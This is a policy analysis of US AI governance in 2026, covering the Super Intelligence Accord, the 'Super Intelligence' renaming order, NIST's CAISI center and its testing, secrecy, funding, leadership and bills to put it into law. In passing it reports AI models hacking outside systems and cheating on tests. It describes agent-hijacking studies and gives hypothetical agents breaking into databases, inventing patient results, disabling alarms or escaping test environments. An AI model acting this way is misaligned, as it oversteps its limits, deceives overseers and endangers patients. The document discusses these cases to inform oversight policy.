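The main political response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet".

The signers agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions internal controls. The standards include protections against "unintended system access", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Security specialists more often say "unauthorized access", which suggests an intruder. If the newspaper's wording is close to the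 Accord's, the signers had the summer's incidents in mind.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vice President Vance promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the text mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something stricter.

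The signers and their hosts disagreed on how much they had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu thought Sacks was treating the job as done.

Events at OpenAI suggest why a company might need more than one layer of control. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but couldn't make the company act. Another internal team might have had the same problem. An independent board committee or an outside auditor would have a better chance of making it act, provided executives couldn't ignore them too.

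At first the Accord had no public timetable. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. On 3 December Reuters reported the first deadlines. The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors could use that month to learn how each company works, but they can't check compliance until the standards exist. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the public won't know whether the auditor found a serious problem unless somebody publishes the report.

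Companies that sell shares to the public also choose and pay their financial auditors, but federal law requires those audits, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The Accord is voluntary, so an AI company could in principle replace an auditor who asked too many questions, and the main harm would be to its reputation.

Trump plans further oversight. The Straits Times reported that he would create a ten-person board on AI safety. The White House later told the Associated Press that he had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

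### One name for all AI

That day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

The legal definition is also the same as before. Under the order, SI includes everything that a federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. Trump's January 2025 order used this definition for "artificial intelligence", according to the text on Counsel Stack. The two terms therefore cover the same systems, including a program that summarizes a hospital patient's records and probably the hospital's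 spam filter.

Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 voted, and 65% chose the first. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order cites no other consultation. The White House also argued that the old name implied that the tools merely copy human thinking.

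Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition of SI for Congress and consider whether it should replace the current legal definition. Wiley's lawyers expect any change to affect the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards and federal research programs. They also warn that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own rules. A company might have to describe the same chatbot as SI in a report to a federal agency and as AI in a report to California.

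Agencies have adopted the name unevenly. At NASA, senior officials pushed to speed up the changes while employees raised concerns, according to Dinner. In December, some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The center was among those that changed quickly. By mid-October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in less than three years. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security", and the "AI" in the abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation". The 2026 renaming followed from an order about vocabulary, so it is weaker evidence of a change in purpose than the 2025 renaming, which came with a new list of tasks and an attack on the center's past.

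NIST's document numbers changed too. The center's earlier guides have "AI" in their numbers, such as NIST AI 800-2 on benchmarks, but its November draft on measuring uplift is numbered SP 2400-801, in a new series ("SP" stands for "Special Publication"). The "801" seems to continue the old 800 numbers, though the drafts on misuse and benchmarks keep their original labels. A researcher who wants all the center's guidance now has to search two series and two names for the same technology.

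### Did "safety" return in substance?

In one respect, the security language broadened to include loss of control. Commerce Secretary Lutnick left loss of control off his list of demonstrable risks in June 2025. By the end of 2026, three agencies had defined the term, and six companies had promised controls that should make loss of control less likely. The White House was also setting deadlines for "safety teams", a phrase that would have been surprising in Lutnick's 2025 statement.

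The government itself has taken on much less. Its only special category for powerful unreleased models still depends on a test of hacking ability, and developers can decline to take part. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, praised the administration's efforts to develop AI in an "innovative and safe manner" but asked Trump to publish the framework behind that process. While the framework stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether officials also check how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack.

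Under President Biden, leading companies also agreed voluntarily to develop their models safely and share details with the center, according to the Associated Press. Biden then required reports on the most powerful models. Trump revoked that requirement in 2025, and the Accord doesn't restore it.

The range of harms is also narrower than in 2023. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to complete its patient records, and some test results are missing. If the agent breaks into a laboratory's database to find them, it has probably caused both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. If it makes up the results instead, a doctor may prescribe the wrong drug, which could do more harm than the break-in. The invented results would be neither kind of incident. They would count as a malfunction in the broader categories that NIST staff proposed in May, but the Accord's reported promises cover controls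 and access, not accuracy.

The word "safety" has therefore returned mainly for accidents that look like cyberattacks. This is understandable because the 2026 incidents were of that kind and the government already had teams, laws and reporting channels for hacking. It has not responded comparably to the less dramatic failures that made up much of NIST's 2024 list.

### A word for systems that exceed human ability

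Giella explains that "superintelligence", a term that predates Trump's order, typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told her that it surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field". Models already beat experts on some written biology tests, but spam filters do not fit this description. Some experts call the government's term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

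Using one name for very different AI incidents can cause confusion about risk. If an official says that the country must prepare for "super intelligence incidents", a reader who knows the usual meaning may imagine a machine that has outwitted humanity, but NIST's workshop on such incidents also covered ordinary malfunctions. Someone who wants to warn about a system that outwits its developers now has to explain that they don't mean an ordinary malfunction, such as an error by a hospital chatbot.

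However, "artificial intelligence" was just as broad, and officials discussed powerful systems by using narrower terms such as "frontier model", which they can still do. The agencies' October guidance on control incidents has "Super Intelligence" in its title but is clear because it describes what the agent did. A name also can't stop anyone from testing a model, and a grand one might even encourage caution. Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

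But the narrower terms don't quite replace the lost one. A model is "frontier" because of the computing power used to train it or its position relative to other models, not because it exceeds people. That difference matters for oversight because an expert can find the mistakes in a mediocre security report, but if a model is much better than any expert, nobody may be able to tell a good report from a subtly dishonest one, and the operator needs other safeguards. Officials can still describe such a system as one that "exceeds expert human performance", which is longer but more precise. Losing the shorter term therefore probably does little harm in technical guidance and more in speeches, news reports and debates in Congress, where a short word is useful.

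Congress could restore the distinction by reserving "super intelligence" for systems that pass some test of ability. But if it replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new name throughout federal law, the confusion would be harder to undo.

Companies that signed the Accord still use the older meaning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon. He wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves. That risk is still missing from Trump's main public documents, although his agencies now call every AI system they own "super intelligence."

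## Did the center's work change with its name?

The center inside NIST has had three names since 2023, and its staff have tested AI models under all of them. In June 2025, FedScoop and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected its core mission to continue. Paulo Carvão of Harvard thought the new name marked a change in priorities.

By December 2026 there was evidence both that the center's work had changed and that it had not. The center had more agreements with developers than the AI Safety Institute ever had, and it used some of the same tests. But its main reports on particular models all covered Chinese models. It had also lost two directors, faced limits on what it could publish and come under closer White House supervision, mostly for reasons unrelated to its name.

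### The work before and after June 2025

Officials seem to have settled on the name late. Five days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release kept most of the body's responsibilities, including international work. The final list of tasks differed more from the old one.

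In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described an approach based on security as "well documented and measurable, but potentially narrow". They argued that one based on safety implies a broader commitment to minimizing harm and accounting for long-term risks. If they were right, the center's output should have narrowed even if its daily work looked the same.

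The institute kept its first name for 19 months and had used its new one for 18 months by early December 2026. The table counts the main public documents, but not blog posts or workshops.

| | AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | The center, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with testing agreements | 2 | 5 |
| Evaluations of American models | 2 | Only as comparisons |
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 0 | 6 |
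| Joint tests with Britain | 2 | At least 1 |
| Guides to measuring AI | 0 | 3 |
| Guides to managing misuse | 1, in two drafts | 0 |
| Guides to synthetic content | 1 | 0 |

The institute spent much of its first year hiring staff and planning, so the totals are weak evidence of which body worked harder. The subjects of their tests are more informative. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, the last of which bears on whether AI could speed up its own progress. The center still tests programming skill, but in its reports on Chinese models it uses the results mainly to show how far behind China is.

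The new name may not explain why the center turned to Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and an institute still called "safety" would probably have tested it too. The old institute seems less likely to have scored answers for Communist Party talking points or tracked downloads. Both activities follow from the tasks Lutnick and the White House set in mid-2025.

The center's research on agents changed less. In January 2025 the institute used a simulated office to study how easily an attacker could hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the best one that testers wrote for the study worked 81% of the time. Later that year the center tested DeepSeek's models in the same kind of simulated office, applying a method from the "safety" period to a foreign adversary's AI with few changes.

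### More agreements and more private testing

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which MeriTalk dates to August 2024. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

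The announcements give different purposes for the testing. In 2024 NIST described the institute's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems. The 2026 announcement doesn't contain the word "safety", and its stated aims include a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Journalists didn't always drop the word. Axios covered the same agreements under the headline *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

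The testing seems at least as demanding as before. Developers often give the center models with reduced or missing safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Testers can work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the institute set up in November 2024, under President Biden.

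By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, including some of unreleased models. Fifteen months earlier, when NIST's staff expected mass firings, Fortune had written that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

The public has seen very little of this work. Even if the two joint reports from 2024 count among the 40, their share is at most:

2 / 40 = 5%

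Companies sometimes report the results of the center's testing themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI said the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them. This was useful work on an American product, and it would have fitted the center's old name or its new one. It also shows why the argument by Carvão and his co-authors is hard to judge, since the center's publications may have narrowed more than its testing.

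### The limits on publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

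The instruction came amid worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would apparently continue its internal tests. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work the center was already doing.

The first objection from Congress came from a Republican senator, Budd (2026), who wrote to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". His argument was based on security and competition, but the word "unsafe" belongs to the older language of safety.

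The center kept publishing some work during the pause. It published three assessments of Chinese models between 17 July and 17 September, and a draft on measuring uplift on 24 November. ABC News reported on 8 November that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad for the whole period since June. The phrase more accurately describes the center's tests of unreleased American models, but the public had seen almost nothing about those before June either.

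Some findings did disappear from the reports. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained that the center had recently stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In 2025, the center had measured Communist Party talking points in the output of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. The Action Plan had specifically called for this work, so a general loss of interest in Chinese AI can't explain the omission.

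Early that month, five Democratic senators had also asked the administration to explain its wider approach to limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

They had little information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the voluntary testing framework was still unpublished in September. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

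The center has good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that described unfixed software flaws a model had found would help attackers, and companies wouldn't lend unreleased models to a tester who revealed their trade secrets. Neither reason requires the center to withhold every score. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set standards. A hospital can't use a classified score to choose a language model the way a family uses a crash rating to choose a car.

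### Money and leadership

The center's funding seems not to have changed with its name. It receives $10 million a year, the same amount that the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, gives for mid-2025. ABC News puts this at about an eighth of the budget of the center's British counterpart, while the memo puts it at about a tenth.

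A small budget affects which risks the center can study. In the earlier example of a laboratory trial, researchers needed about 862 people to detect a doubling of novices' success from 5% to 10%. Suppose that each participant cost $5,000 in pay, materials and supervision. The trial would cost:

862 × $5,000 = $4.31 million

Answering one question about one model can cost more than 40% of the center's annual allocation. A benchmark that software can run and grade costs far less, so a center with little money will tend to choose benchmarks, whether officials call the danger "safety" or "security".

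The Federation's memo credits the center with consistently rigorous evaluations despite this shortage, but proposes a much larger body, with 80 to 150 technical staff, that would test for deception and power-seeking as well as weapons. It would need a highly secure computing facility because some tests require a model's weights, and a tester who holds the weights of the best American models becomes a target for foreign spies. Setting up the whole body would cost $155 million to $275 million, and its annual budget would be $67 million to $155 million.

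The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the job four days later. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic. Gizmodo notes that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" and that the administration had designated it a supply chain risk.

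Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, succeeded Burns and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason. The post was always meant to be temporary, according to The Hill, so Fall's departure is weaker evidence of a conflict than Burns's. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while still running NIST, and the center had no permanent leader as of November.

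The center was also losing its role in federal cybersecurity work. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the center among the agencies developing the project. Lutnick had listed cybersecurity first among his examples of demonstrable risks, but it had become the area where other agencies were most likely to replace the center.

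### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, the arrangement began around the time the White House removed Burns.

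In November, ABC News reported a slightly different version, in which two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In both accounts, the center formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about hacking and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. For example, if the center found that a model was likely to break out of its test environment, and the president had just praised the company that made it, an official at NIST could send that result to other agencies as a technical finding, while an official who reports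 to the White House might first have to persuade someone who had helped arrange the praise.

Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps funding. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI. The omission from Gold Eagle gives this argument some support. So does the Federation's own memo, which recommended giving the center's director a direct line to the president and the National Security Council.

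But the Federation wanted Congress to write that role into law, whereas the present role is informal and the White House can change it at any time. Cairncross, one of the two officials now supervising the center's leaders, had also reportedly told the center to stop publishing. Its independence has already been restricted, and by November there was no public sign of a larger budget. The critics therefore have the better evidence so far. A published finding that embarrassed a major American developer would be good evidence against their view.

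### How much can the name explain?

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name more than three and a half months before the United States did. Its AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than the American center and still studies models that misbehave without an adversary. For example, it has published how often leading American models cheat on its hacking tests. An institute with "security" in its name can evidently still study these subjects and publish its findings.

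The timing is also evidence against the name being the cause of the center's troubles in 2026. The threat of mass dismissals came before the renaming. The center then published evaluations under its new name for a year before the White House intervened, and Burns lost the job over a dispute about Anthropic.

Lutnick's instructions of June 2025 had a clearer effect, but they did more than change vocabulary by ordering staff to compare American AI with adversaries' AI. The center's six reports on Chinese models and the renegotiated agreements resulted directly from these instructions. If Lutnick had issued the same instructions but kept the center's old name, the reports would probably look much the same.

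Some of those instructions originated in industry. Carvão and colleagues point out that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed reimagining the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government. In June Lutnick made the center industry's primary point of contact.

Carvão and his co-authors also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. They found that 41% of submissions from large technology companies favored faster development, while nearly 94% of civil society respondents emphasized the public interest, responsible AI and safety. By these figures, the new priorities suited some groups much better than others, though people who send comments to the government aren't a random sample of the public.

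The language of security may have affected the center's work indirectly, by making it seem natural to involve the NSA and classify test results. A test of whether a hospital chatbot invents patients' results, for example, would probably not be classified if it were seen as a safety matter. Trump's June 2026 order both involved the NSA and classified results. But a government that still spoke of "safety" might have classified some of the same tests, because Biden's officials had also connected the institute with intelligence agencies and the models of 2026 were far better at hacking than earlier ones.

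### Two bills to put the center into law

No law requires the center to exist, so a Commerce Secretary could rename it again or close it. Two bills would change this. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the first, by Representative Jay Obernolte, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's 16 June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), addresses most of the center's problems but leaves gaps.

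| Problem | What the House bill would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | Require the center within 60 days | The provision would expire after five years |
| No permanent director | Require an appointment within three months | The director would have no special protection from dismissal |
| Small budget | Authorize $20 million a year | Congress would still have to provide the money |
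| Withheld findings | Let the director publish evaluations | Publication would be optional |
| Exclusion from decisions | Include the director in White House discussions between agencies on AI policy | Other officials could ignore the director's advice |

Under this bill, the White House could still have removed Burns after four days. The publication clause is a modest improvement because it would give the director the legal authority to decide whether to publish. But a director who feared dismissal might not use that authority, and the center couldn't release a company's information without the company's consent.

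Twenty million dollars would double the present allocation and equal about a quarter of the British budget. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on specially hired technical experts, which the June text sets at 15.

The bill would give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the abbreviation CAISI. The bill's entry for the law's table of contents still has "Standards" where it should have "Security".

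The bill describes risk in terms close to Lutnick's and doesn't use the word "safety". It would have the center measure risks "including national security risks and economic security risks", and it names cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. It also lists seven threats to AI systems, such as jailbreaks, data leaks and model extraction.

Loss of control and deception are not named, but the director could evaluate "any relevant" AI system, and the center would support standards on reliability, robustness and interpretability. Reliability could cover a chatbot that invents a patient's test results or an agent that switches off an alarm, but the director wouldn't have to look for either problem.

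The bill is also more open than Trump's order about how to decide which models deserve special attention. The center would have 180 days to consult developers and others and publish a definition of a "covered frontier system". Companies could then see which capabilities bring a system into the category, whereas the order's threshold for "covered frontier models" is classified.

Congress may give some of the missing subjects to other parts of NIST. On the same day, the committee approved bills on tracing the origin of digital content, recording flaws in AI systems and measuring data centers' energy and water use. None of these was among the center's tasks in June 2025.

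The other bill to authorize the center is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced on 26 February 2026. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, it would have the center work with industry to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines. The bill would also create test facilities with the national laboratories and form a coalition with allies on AI standards. The coalition would be closer to the old institute's international role than to Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation.

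The two sponsors described the bill mainly in terms of innovation and American values, though Cantwell said it would help people use AI in "a safe and secure manner". An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, but a few Republicans opposed adding it to the annual defense bill, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the committee.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte also included the center in his broader draft bill with Lori Trahan, which would override many state AI laws. Being part of a larger bill could help the center gain a basis in law, but its legal status would then depend on the much more disputed question of whether to override state laws.
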